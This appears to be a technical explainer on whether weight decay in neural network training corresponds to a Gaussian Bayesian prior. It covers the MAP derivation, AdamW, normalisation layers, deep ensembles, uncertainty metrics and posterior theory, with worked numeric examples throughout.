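# Weight decay as a substitute for Bayesian priors in neural networks

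## The basic ideas of weight decay, priors and ensembles

Weight decay is a technique for training neural networks that shrinks each weight by a small fraction at every training step, which keeps the weights from growing large. Textbooks and research papers often describe it as a Gaussian prior, a bell-shaped probability distribution, centred on zero, over the values the weights might take. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the starting point for a full account of what the data leave uncertain. A single network trained with weight decay provides part of that account with a small fraction of the computation that the full account requires. Researchers disagree about how large that part is and whether training several networks enlarges it.

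### Weights, gradient descent and decay

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights, and current networks have millions or billions of them. An input, such as the pixels of a photograph, passes through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. In a classifier, the last layer converts its totals into probabilities, so each setting w of the weights gives a probability p(y | x, w) of label y for input x.

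Training looks for a setting that makes the labels in the training data probable. The guiding quantity is the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data regarded as a function of the unknown parameters. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, introduces it with a coin that lands heads 17 times in 20 tosses. If p is the chance of heads, the probability of that outcome is 1140 p¹⁷(1 − p)³, which comes to about 0.001 for a fair coin and peaks at 0.24 when p = 0.85. A network's likelihood is the same kind of object with millions of unknowns in place of one. Practitioners minimise its negative logarithm, which turns a product over the n training examples into a sum:

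L(w) = − Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)

Gradient descent does the minimising. At each step the algorithm computes the gradient ∇L, the direction along which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction: w ← w − α∇L(w), where α is the learning rate. Most training runs estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples, a variant with the name stochastic gradient descent. Weight decay adds one factor to the step:

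w ← (1 − λ)w − α∇L(w)

With λ = 0.00005, a weight of 2 loses 0.0001 per step before the gradient acts on it, and a weight whose gradient is zero decays exponentially towards zero. L2 regularisation instead adds a penalty (c/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The gradient of that penalty is cw, so a plain gradient step subtracts an additional αcw, which is equivalent to weight decay with λ = αc. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) state this equality as a proposition for stochastic gradient descent and prove that it fails for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient separately for each weight.

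Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, explained why shrinking the weights helps in a linear network. When there are fewer examples than weights, many weight settings fit the training data perfectly. A tiny decay selects the smallest of them, which is also the best choice on average. When the labels contain random errors, a decay of the right size also stops the network from fitting some of those errors. Krogh and Hertz then trained a network of about 8,400 weights to pronounce English words. With decay, it made smaller errors on 1,000 words outside the training set.

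### From a Gaussian prior to a squared penalty

In the Bayesian approach a modeller chooses a prior p(w) before seeing the data D. Bayes' rule combines it with the likelihood to give the posterior, the distribution over weights once the data are in:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The denominator is the same for every w, so it has no bearing on which weights are most probable. The setting with the highest posterior density is the MAP estimate, short for maximum a posteriori. Suppose now that the prior gives every weight an independent Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance s². Four lines lead from there to the squared penalty:

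1. Bayes' rule without its constant: p(w | D) ∝ p(w) × Πᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w).
2. Negative logarithms of both sides: −log p(w | D) = L(w) − log p(w) + constant.
3. The Gaussian prior: −log p(w) = ‖w‖²/(2s²) + constant.
4. Hence the w that maximises the posterior is the w that minimises L(w) + ‖w‖²/(2s²).

Line 4 is L2 regularisation with c = 1/s², so a narrow prior means a strong penalty. L is a sum, but most training code minimises the average loss per example, and dividing everything by n turns c into 1/(ns²). With 50,000 examples and c = 0.0005 on the average loss, the implied prior has variance 1/(50,000 × 0.0005) = 0.04, or a standard deviation of 0.2. Factors of one half can also get lost. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) gives the penalty for a prior of precision λ (one over the variance) as λ‖w‖², which is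 twice the penalty in line 4.

The same algebra explains a result of Krogh and Hertz, who found that the best penalty strength in their linear network equals the variance of the label noise divided by the mean square of the true weights. For regression with Gaussian noise of variance σ², the loss in line 4 is the squared error over 2σ², and multiplying through by σ² gives a penalty coefficient of σ²/s², the same ratio. Krogh and Hertz derived it by averaging the test error over random true weights, which amounts to assuming a prior. Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, derived the penalty in a third way, by counting the bits needed to transmit a network's weights. Under a zero-mean Gaussian code, that number grows with the sum of the squared weights.

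Weight decay is still commonly given a Bayesian label. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for fine-tuning models that handle both images and text, lists ordinary fine-tuning with a weight decay of 0.01 as "MAP". Not everyone who applies weight decay has a prior in mind, though. According to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), the largest language models have so much training data that overfitting is unlikely, and the main benefit of decay is to stabilise training and lower the final loss. The derivation also requires, among other things, an optimiser that treats the penalty as plain gradient descent does.

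### What a Bayesian does with the posterior

A MAP estimate is a by-product of Bayesian inference. The main product is the Bayesian model average, in which every weight setting contributes a prediction in proportion to its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

A network that predicts in this way, exactly or approximately, is a Bayesian neural network. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023) write in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* that point solutions such as the MAP estimate "are not Bayesian per se", because they skip the averaging.

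In the coin example, suppose the prior is flat, treating every value of p alike, and a single toss comes up heads. The most probable value is then p = 1, and predicting from it alone gives heads a probability of 1 on every later toss. Averaging over the posterior instead gives heads a probability of 2/3. After 17 heads in 20 tosses, the most probable value is 0.85 and the average is 0.82, so the two predictions nearly agree. How close a large network is to the one-toss case depends on how well its data determine its weights.

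For a neural network, the integral has no closed form and has one dimension per weight, so practical methods approximate it. Four of these methods appear often in the literature.

- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which Neal (1995), in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, brought to this field, treats w as the position of a particle moving over the landscape of the negative log posterior and records where it goes, so that over a long enough run the recorded positions follow the true posterior.
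- Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts the means and variances until the result lies as close to the posterior as the family allows.
- The Laplace approximation takes a trained network and places a Gaussian around its weights, wide where the loss is flat and narrow where it curves steeply.
- Dropout at test time, or Monte Carlo dropout, switches off a random selection of units on each of several passes over the same input and averages the predictions.

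Of these, only HMC converges on the exact posterior, and it is by far the most expensive.

### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed a much simpler method: train several networks separately, five by default, and average the probabilities they output. Each network is trained on the full training set, but with its own random starting weights and its own random ordering of the examples. If three networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the ensemble's probability is 0.6. The networks can optionally be trained on slightly perturbed inputs as well. Giving each network a random resample of the data, which is standard with other kinds of model, made results worse, because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples and the random starting weights already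 provided enough variety.

They offered the method as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks and mentioned a prior only as a possible extension. The method does not require weight decay, and Samplawski and colleagues build their ensembles from ten members trained without it. When the members are trained with weight decay, each is at least approximately a MAP estimate, so the ensemble can be interpreted as Bayesian. *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) describes the ensemble as replacing the posterior with a few point masses, one at each member's weights. These points can lie far apart because a network's posterior has many separate peaks, or modes, and different random starts tend to lead to different ones. A Laplace approximation covers the neighbourhood of one mode.

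Opinions differ on how well deep ensembles replace Bayesian averaging. In the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call them the de facto gold standard, but note that they lack the formal justification of traditional Bayesian approximations. *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!* (2026) accepts that averaging diverse members approximates the Bayesian average well, but objects that the gains from ensembles of MAP solutions level off quickly as members are added, and that such ensembles give no information about the spread of plausible weights around each mode.

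### Ignorance and noise

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the labels or measurements, which collecting more data of the same kind does not remove. The eye-disease benchmark of Band and colleagues contains both. Some retina photographs are blurred or wrongly labeled, and others come from a different country, patient population and camera than the training photographs. In their scheme, software makes the diagnoses that have low uncertainty and sends the rest to a doctor. This works only if uncertainty is higher on the photographs the software is likely to misdiagnose.

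The usual way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is to compare the entropies of a set of predictions, made by either posterior samples or ensemble members. Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log p, is 0 for a certain prediction and, with natural logarithms, 0.69 for an even split between two labels. The entropy of the averaged prediction measures the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual predictions is the aleatoric part, and the remainder is the epistemic part.

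Suppose two ensemble members both give "diseased" a probability of 0.5. The total uncertainty and each member's own entropy are both 0.69, so the epistemic part is zero. The members agree that the two outcomes are equally likely. If one member instead gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is still 0.5 and the total still 0.69, but each member's entropy is only 0.33, which leaves 0.37 of epistemic uncertainty. For a single network the epistemic part is always zero, because there is no other member to disagree with it. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that the split is a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as noise under one model and as ignorance under another.

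### Four measures of uncertainty

The negative log-likelihood on test data is the same loss used in training, averaged over examples outside the training set. If a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on one example and 0.1 on another, the two terms are 0.11 and 2.30, and the score is their average, 1.20. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score a lot. For example, a probability of 0.001 for the correct label adds 6.9 before averaging.

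The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with the first label correct, it is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues divide by the number of labels, which gives 0.047, so scores from different papers may not be directly comparable. Both the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood are proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probabilities. For an event that happens 70% of the time, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected negative log-likelihood of 0.61, while a forecast of 0.9 has a worse 0.76.

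Expected calibration error measures calibration alone, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at 95% confidence, of which 51 are right, and 40 at 65% confidence, of which 26 are right. The first bin has a gap of 0.10 and the second has none, so the error is 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06. The result depends on the choice of bins. An uninformative model can also get a perfect score, since giving every answer a probability of 0.5 on a balanced yes-or-no test produces an error of zero.

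The standard measure of how well a model spots unfamiliar inputs is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The curve plots detections against false alarms as the alarm threshold changes, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. If three familiar inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.5 and 0.9, the unfamiliar input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so a model can do well on it with badly calibrated probabilities.

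As commonly applied, all four measures score predictions one label at a time, so they do not evaluate joint predictions, which assign probabilities to several labels together. Whether or not joint predictions are evaluated, the case for weight decay as a substitute for Bayesian inference depends on what is lost by using only the mode of the posterior instead of the whole distribution, and on whether an ensemble of modes recovers it.

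## When weight decay equals a Gaussian prior and when it does not

A Gaussian prior translates exactly into a squared penalty, but this result assumes plain gradient descent run until the weights converge, with the same penalty on every weight and independent training examples. Few current networks are trained this way. Some departures from these conditions change only the width of the implied prior, while under others no prior fixed in advance matches the weight decay.

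### Converting a coefficient into a variance

For a loss averaged over N examples and a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², which plain gradient descent with learning rate α applies by shrinking each weight by a fraction αλ per step, the matching Gaussian prior has

variance = 1/(Nλ)

With 50,000 examples and λ = 0.0005, this gives the variance of 0.04 calculated earlier. The formula can also be used to find λ from a prior variance. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues sampled the posterior of an image classifier using 40,960 training images and a prior variance of 0.2. Ordinary training with the same prior would need λ = 1/(40,960 × 0.2), or about 0.00012.

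Other papers define λ differently, which makes mistakes easy. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations*, use a summed loss and let λ be the precision of the prior, so the prior variance is 1/λ. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, also sum the loss but write the penalty as λ‖w‖², so the variance is 1/(2λ). A coefficient of 0.0005 can therefore mean a variance of 0.04, 2,000 or 1,000, depending on the convention. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026) gives the variance as 1/λ for a loss averaged over N examples, which omits the factor N.

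People who rely on the Bayesian interpretation of weight decay do not always apply it consistently. According to Kristiadi and colleagues, users of the Laplace approximation commonly retune the prior precision after training to improve the uncertainty estimates. They then estimate the uncertainty under a different prior from the one used to train the weights.

The implied prior can also change with the learning rate α. If the code shrinks the weights by a constant fraction δ per step instead of αλ, the implied penalty coefficient is δ/α, so a tenfold drop in the learning rate during training makes the prior variance ten times smaller. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* instead proposes an additional factor that reduces the decay as the learning rate falls from its peak. Under plain gradient descent, this factor would make the implied prior widen through training and end up flat.

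### Adam, AdamW and the missing log-prior

Most large networks train with Adam or a relative of it. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and it divides the first by the square root of the second, so that weights with small gradients still move at a useful speed. There are two ways to add decay. Leaving out small correction terms, Adam with L2 regularisation performs

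g = ∇L(w) + λw
m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
w ← w − α m/√v

while AdamW, the variant that Loshchilov and Hutter introduced, performs

g = ∇L(w)
m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
w ← (1 − αλ)w − α m/√v

PyTorch, a widely used software library, uses the shrink factor 1 − αλ, as *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) explains. Loshchilov and Hutter's original version omits α.

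In the L2 version, g is the gradient of the penalised loss. Dividing g by √v changes how fast each weight moves, but the weights can converge only where g is zero. *A Polyak-Ruppert Central Limit Theorem for SA-Adam with Momentum* (2026) uses this fact to extend its convergence theorem to L2 regularisation, and notes that the theorem does not cover AdamW.

AdamW does not divide the pull towards zero by √v. Suppose that v and the weights have stopped changing. The two parts of the update must then cancel, so for weight i the gradient of the loss equals −λ√vᵢwᵢ. A penalty of (λ/2)Σᵢ√vᵢwᵢ², which gives each weight its own coefficient, leads to the same condition, and Loshchilov and Hutter prove the equivalence for fixed v. The prior variance of weight i would be 1/(Nλ√vᵢ). With N = 50,000 and λ = 0.01, a weight whose gradients have a typical size of 0.001 gets a variance of 2, and a weight whose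 gradients are typically 0.1 gets 0.02. These variances depend on gradients from the training data, whereas a prior must be chosen before seeing the data. They also change with the batch size, since smaller batches give noisier gradients, and at every step during training. AdamW's pull is therefore not the gradient of any fixed log-prior.

The Bayesian scaling with N also fails under AdamW. In Bayesian inference, multiplying the summed loss by ten is equivalent to seeing every example ten times, which should make the prior matter less. But Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, recall an observation by Zhuang and colleagues that multiplying the loss by a positive constant leaves AdamW's path unchanged, because m and √v grow by the same factor.

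For language models, the naive conversion can be far off. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes λ = 0.1 as a kind of default for pretraining, the first and longest phase of training. For a model that trains on 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words), Nλ is 10¹² and the prior's standard deviation is one millionth. A network drawn from that prior would compute almost nothing. Actual weights are far larger. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) estimates the size at which growth from gradient steps and shrinkage from decay balance under AdamW, which comes to roughly √(α/λ) per weight. With α = 0.0006 and λ = 0.1, that is 0.08, about 80,000 times the prior's supposed standard deviation.

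What AdamW minimises is only partly known. Xie and Li prove that if AdamW uses all the data at every step and the weights converge, they reach a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the original loss, without a penalty, subject to every weight staying between −1/λ and 1/λ. These bounds arise because, under a steady gradient, m/√v approaches plus or minus 1. Each step, the gradient term then moves a weight by about α and the decay shrinks it by αλ|w|, and the two balance at |w| = 1/λ.

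The Bayesian counterpart of that constraint is a uniform prior over a box, which for λ = 0.1 extends from −10 to 10. The prior does not favor small weights inside the box, and the box's width does not depend on N. The theorem assumes convergence, a learning rate that never rises and β₁ ≤ β₂. Xie and Li give a counterexample with β₁ > β₂. Typical weights are nearer 0.08 than 10, so the box is probably not very relevant to ordinary runs, where small batches keep the gradients noisy.

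Practitioners have mostly chosen AdamW, the version without the prior. Loshchilov and Hutter found that it reduced test error by 15% relative to Adam with L2 regularisation on image classification. *FAdam* (2024) proposes keeping the penalty out of the running averages but applying the same gradient-based rescaling to the decay as to the loss gradient. The weights would then settle where the penalised loss has zero gradient, so they could again be interpreted as a MAP estimate.

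### Bayesian filtering as a reading of AdamW

Aitchison (2018), in *Bayesian filtering unifies adaptive and non-adaptive neural network optimization methods*, recovers AdamW from Bayes' rule by inferring the best value of one weight given the current values of all the others, rather than a fixed set of weights. That best value drifts because the optimiser keeps changing the other weights.

Aitchison models the drift as a random walk with a slight pull towards zero. At each step the target shrinks by a small fraction δ and receives Gaussian noise of variance α². Each gradient is a noisy measurement of the distance between the current weight and the target. The optimiser then becomes a Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements, and alternates two moves:

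1. Predict where the target has gone, which multiplies the current estimate by (1 − δ).
2. Correct the prediction by the gradient times the estimate's own variance, so that uncertain weights move further.

The shrinkage happens in the prediction step, regardless of the gradient, as in AdamW's decoupled decay. When gradients are large, the variance used in the correction step settles near α divided by the root mean square gradient, which is Adam's step size. When gradients are small, the variance settles at a constant, giving a constant step size as in plain gradient descent. Loshchilov and Hutter adopted this account as a justification for AdamW.

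Aitchison also chooses a sensible prior variance, about 0.001, based on common learning rates and batch sizes, and checks it against the usual variance for random starting weights, which is one over the number of inputs. A typical image-processing unit with 100 channels and a 3 × 3 patch has 900 inputs, which again gives about 0.001.

Aitchison's derivation ties δ to that variance, but the final algorithm makes δ a free setting. A random walk with noise variance α² and shrinkage δ = αλ implies a long-run variance of α/(2λ), which does not depend on N. For α = 0.0006 and λ = 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.055, close to the 0.08 from the balance of growth and decay and far from one millionth.

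Aitchison's filtering argument is the best Bayesian case for AdamW, but it is narrower than the MAP reading. Its prior describes how a target moves during optimisation, so changing the learning rate changes the prior. Aitchison modelled this movement as a random walk because the true movement is intractable, and approximated the curvature of the loss by the squared gradient. The filter's variance for each weight assumes the other weights are fixed at their current estimates, so it leaves out any uncertainty the weights share, and standard training discards even that variance. The argument explains why the decay should bypass Adam's division, but it does not show that the trained network is the peak of a posterior over networks.

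### Normalisation layers

Normalisation layers rescale the signals inside a network to a standard size. Batch normalisation, the best-known kind, takes each unit's weighted sum, subtracts its mean over the current batch of examples, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned gain and offset. If all of a unit's incoming weights double, its weighted sums and their standard deviation also double, so the division cancels the change and the network computes the same function.

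van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, concluded that an L2 penalty on such weights has no regularising effect. The weights can shrink without any cost to the fit, so λ has no influence on which function is best. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood depends only on the direction of the weight vector, while the Gaussian prior density keeps rising as the vector gets shorter. The posterior density has no peak, and there is no MAP estimate. Averaging over the whole posterior would not give λ a role either, because a Gaussian centred on zero with equal variances treats all directions alike, however wide it is.

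The penalty still changes training, through the learning rate. When the weight vector becomes half as long, its gradient becomes twice as large, and the resulting step is four times as large relative to the vector. Plain gradient descent thus has an effective learning rate of α/‖w‖², and for Adam, whose steps do not grow with the gradient, it is α/‖w‖. Noise in the gradients lengthens the vector and decay shortens it. Van Laarhoven calculated that under stochastic gradient descent the length settles at a value proportional to the fourth root of α/λ, which makes the effective rate proportional to √(αλ). (The paper prints this as √(α/λ), but its own conclusion that the best α is proportional to 1/λ requires the product.)

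An experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, supported the calculation. Settings with the same effective learning rate had roughly the same test error. When van Laarhoven rescaled the weights to length 1 after every step, λ had almost no effect, except at very large values.

Later work extends the point to networks that are not exactly scale-invariant. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier with different learning rates and the same λ. After a final phase at a common small rate, several runs had the same training loss and weight norm, and hence the same penalised loss, but different test errors. Under the MAP reading, these networks have equal posterior density, so density cannot explain the differences in test error.

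D'Angelo and colleagues then trained a language model with 124 million weights, with and without decay. The gap between training and test loss was close to zero even without decay, so there was almost no overfitting for a regulariser to reduce. They also trained a model without decay on a learning-rate schedule chosen to match the effective rate of the decayed runs, and it reproduced the whole loss curve. This worked only at full numerical precision. In the lower-precision format that most large runs use, the model without decay diverged, so decay has a practical use there that is unrelated to priors. They did no large-scale experiments, but Kosson and colleagues reach a similar view from larger language models and describe weight decay as a second learning-rate setting.

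*How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* (2025) reports experiments that average the weights of separately trained networks. In networks with normalisation layers, increasing the weight decay coefficient λ affected the result much as increasing the learning rate did. In a simple network without these layers, which serves as a control, different values of λ had similar effects.

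Networks without normalisation have a weaker symmetry that also complicates the prior. With the common ReLU activation, which passes positive signals unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones does not change the network's function but does change the penalty. Kobialka and colleagues work through the simplest linear case, where two weights multiply to give a slope. For a slope of 4, the penalty is ½(2² + 2²) = 4 with weights 2 and 2, and 8.5 with weights 4 and 1. The smallest possible penalty is always the absolute value of the slope, so a Gaussian prior on the weights leads the MAP estimate to penalise the slope by its absolute value, which pushes small slopes to exactly zero. A prior that respected the symmetry would have infinite total mass.

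### Counting augmented data

Image classifiers usually train on randomly cropped, flipped or rotated copies of each photograph. Over 200 passes through 50,000 photographs, a network may see 10 million different images. With λ = 0.0005, the corresponding prior variance is 0.04 if N is 50,000 and 0.0002 if N is 10 million. Neither count is right, because an altered copy adds some information, but less than a new photograph would.

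Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann (2022), in *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks*, calculated the correct count in a toy problem: estimating the mean of a Gaussian with variance σ² from samples that each appear B times, with fresh noise of variance τ² added to each copy. Treating the copies as independent gives the correct posterior only after the log-likelihood is divided by

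T = (τ² + Bσ²)/(τ² + σ²)

With ten copies and τ = σ, T is 5.5, and the ten copies count as 1.8 independent examples. As τ approaches zero, the copies become identical and T approaches 10, so they count as one example. In regression, how much the copies count also depends on the function the network has to learn. If the true outputs do not change under the alterations, the errors on the copies are perfectly correlated and the copies add nothing.

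Nobody knows the effective N for real networks. *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues, 2021) constructs several principled likelihoods for augmented data, because the usual randomly perturbed loss is not a valid log-likelihood. Izmailov and colleagues left augmentation out of their sampling study partly for that reason.

### Exempt weights and training length

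Many training recipes apply no decay to biases, the constants added to each unit's sum, or to the gains of normalisation layers. A weight without decay has a flat prior, one with infinite variance, which can leave the network without a posterior. If the classifier separates its training data perfectly, raising the final gain pushes the probability of every correct answer toward 1. The likelihood then stays high as the gain goes to infinity, so its product with a flat prior has infinite total mass. The problem doesn't show up in training because training stops after finitely many steps.

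The exemption is also odd because, in a network with normalisation layers, the exempt final gain determines the scale of the output and the decayed weights do not. Van Laarhoven did not decay gains and offsets, and reported that decaying them made no difference in preliminary experiments. Recipes also differ on whether to decay embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports better results from a recipe that decays them when a model trains on the same text many times.

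Early stopping also acts as a prior. Suppose the loss is quadratic in one weight, with curvature h, and the weight starts at zero. After t steps of gradient descent at learning rate α, the weight has moved a fraction 1 − (1 − αh)ᵗ of the way to its best value. Under an L2 penalty with coefficient λ, it would end at a fraction h/(h + λ). For small h these fractions are about αth and h/λ, so stopping after t steps is equivalent to a penalty with λ = 1/(αt). A run of 20,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 has an implicit coefficient of 0.0005, equal to the explicit one in the first example. In low-curvature directions, combining early stopping with that explicit penalty is like using a coefficient of about 0.0008, which reduces the implied prior variance from 0.04 to 0.025. If a network starts from random weights, early stopping pulls towards those weights rather than zero.

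If weight decay were a fixed prior, the best λ would fall in proportion to the amount of data and would not depend on the length of training. Loshchilov and Hutter found that longer runs on the same images do best with less decay, which contradicts the second prediction. Their finding fits better with work by Wang and Aitchison, which Han and colleagues cite, showing that AdamW's weights are a moving average of past updates. The average covers roughly the last 1/(αλ) steps, so less decay lengthens it, and a longer run may need a longer average.

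Language-model results are harder to interpret because data and training steps usually increase together. For a model with a billion weights, Han and colleagues found the lowest pretraining loss at λ = 0.6 with 20 tokens per weight. With 140 tokens per weight, λ = 0.1 gave a lower loss than 0.3 or 1.0. A fixed prior predicts close to this sixfold reduction in λ for seven times the data, but so does a memory of past updates proportional to the length of the run.

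Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on a fixed dataset for many passes, until they overfitted. The best λ was 30 times larger than standard practice. Weight decay improves generalization here, as Krogh and Hertz described. A Gaussian prior also calls for a stronger penalty when data is scarcer, but this penalty is too strong for a realistic prior, since a λ of 3 with 200 million tokens corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.00004.

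Han and colleagues also fine-tuned their models, training them further on specific tasks such as mathematical reasoning. The pretraining decay that gave the best results after fine-tuning was usually higher than the one that gave the lowest pretraining loss. For the billion-weight model with 20 tokens per weight, the two values were 1.0 and 0.6. A prior belief about the weights would not depend on whether the developer wanted to improve pretraining loss or fine-tuned performance.

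## What a posterior guarantees that a single trained network does not

Even if weight decay matches a Gaussian prior and training finds the exact MAP estimate, the network is only at the highest point of the posterior. Most theorems in Bayesian statistics concern the whole posterior, and few carry over to its highest point. Some of these theorems require a correct prior, some hold for any prior, and a few hold even for crude approximations of the posterior.

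### The best expected score

Suppose the true weights w are a random draw from the prior, and that the training data D and a new label y both follow the likelihood under w. Among all rules that turn D and a new input x into a forecast q(y), the Bayesian model average has the lowest expected negative log-likelihood. The proof is short:

1. Given D, the weights follow the posterior, so the distribution of the new label, p(y | x, D), is the Bayesian model average.
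2. The expected score of a forecast q is −Σ p(y | x, D) log q(y), summed over labels. It exceeds the score of the Bayesian average by Σ p log(p/q), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q.
3. The logarithm is concave, so Σ p log(q/p) ≤ log Σ p(q/p) = log Σ q = log 1 = 0. The excess in step 2 is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when q = p.

A MAP forecast is one possible q, so step 2 gives its exact expected score. In the coin example with a flat prior and a single head, the average forecast of 2/3 has an expected score of 0.64. The MAP forecast of 1 has an infinite expected score, because it gives zero probability to tails, which comes up on the next toss one time in three. After 17 heads in 20 tosses, the MAP forecast's expected score is only 0.004 worse than the average forecast's.

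The theorem averages over true weights drawn from the prior. If the prior is wrong, the theorem no longer applies, and the MAP forecast can beat the average. A weaker guarantee holds for any data. Suppose a Bayesian forecaster predicts the examples one at a time, updating after each. Its total log loss is −log p(D). Since p(D) is the sum of p(w) p(D | w) over all candidate weight settings w, it is at least p(w*) p(D | w*), where w* is the best candidate. The forecaster's total loss therefore exceeds that of w* by at most log(1/p(w*)). For 1,000 equally probable candidates, this is 6.9 nats, however long the sequence. For continuous weights, a small region around w* replaces the single candidate. The bound requires exact averaging. It does not hold for a forecaster who predicts from the MAP estimate each time. With a coin and a uniform prior, for example, the MAP estimate after one head gives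 tails zero probability, so a tail on the next toss produces infinite loss.

### Where the mode sits

If a million weights have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2, the density is highest where every weight is zero. However, the squared length of a random draw is a sum of a million terms that average 0.04, so it is about 40,000, and the length is about 200. The length has a standard deviation of only 0.14, so the chance of a draw shorter than 199 is about one in a trillion. The density at zero is e^500,000 times the density at a typical draw, but the region near zero has so little volume that draws almost never land there.

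Data change this only in the directions they determine. If 50,000 examples determine 50,000 directions in weight space, posterior draws still have a length of about 195 in the other 950,000, where the MAP estimate has length zero. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, the MAP estimate still gives the posterior mean prediction, because the mode of a Gaussian posterior is also its mean, but it loses the spread of predictions. In a nonlinear network, the spread of the weights can also shift the average prediction, so the MAP network's prediction may differ from the average.

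The mode also depends on the parameterization. Suppose log s has a standard normal distribution. The mode of log s is 0, which corresponds to s = 1. The density of s has an additional factor of 1/s, because equal steps in log s cover unequal steps in s. Its logarithm is −log s − (log s)²/2 plus a constant, and setting the derivative to zero gives log s = −1, so the mode of s is e⁻¹, or about 0.37. Probabilities do not depend on the parameterization, so the chance that s is below 1 is one half in either case.

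The earlier network in which two weights multiply to give a slope has the same problem. Suppose each weight has a standard normal prior and the data are a single measurement of the slope, equal to 4, with noise variance 1. If we optimise over the weights, the smallest penalty for a given slope is again its absolute value, so the MAP estimate minimises (slope − 4)²/2 + |slope| and gives a slope of 3. If we optimise over the slope directly, the MAP slope is 0 whatever the measurement, because the prior density of a product of two Gaussians goes to infinity at zero. The posterior mean and every posterior probability are the same in both versions, because the prior beliefs and the data are the same.

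This invariance requires the exact posterior, but not a correct prior. The Laplace approximation starts from the mode, and variational inference with an independent Gaussian for each weight fits a distribution that is Gaussian in only one set of coordinates, so both results depend on the choice of coordinates.

### Convergence to the true function

Another group of theorems drops the assumption that the truth is a draw from the prior. They fix one true function f₀ and let the number of examples n grow. A posterior contracts at rate ε if the probability it gives to functions further from f₀ than a large multiple of ε tends to zero. Suppose each label is f₀(x) plus Gaussian noise, where x has d components and f₀ has smoothness β, roughly the number of bounded derivatives. The best rate that any method can achieve for all such functions is

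ε = n^(−β/(2β+d))

For β = 2, halving the error takes 8 times as much data with two inputs and 2⁵² times as much with 100 inputs.

Until recently, theorems for neural networks required priors that few people use, such as priors that set many weights to exactly zero. Kong and Kim (2024), in *Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors*, proved the first near-optimal rate for independent Gaussian priors. They show that a network with weights below a fixed bound can approximate f₀ well, so a Gaussian prior of fixed width puts enough probability near that network. The prior probability that all T weights land close to their targets shrinks exponentially in T, and the proof requires this probability to stay above about e^(−nε²). T must therefore be no larger than about n^(d/(2β+d)), up to logarithmic factors.

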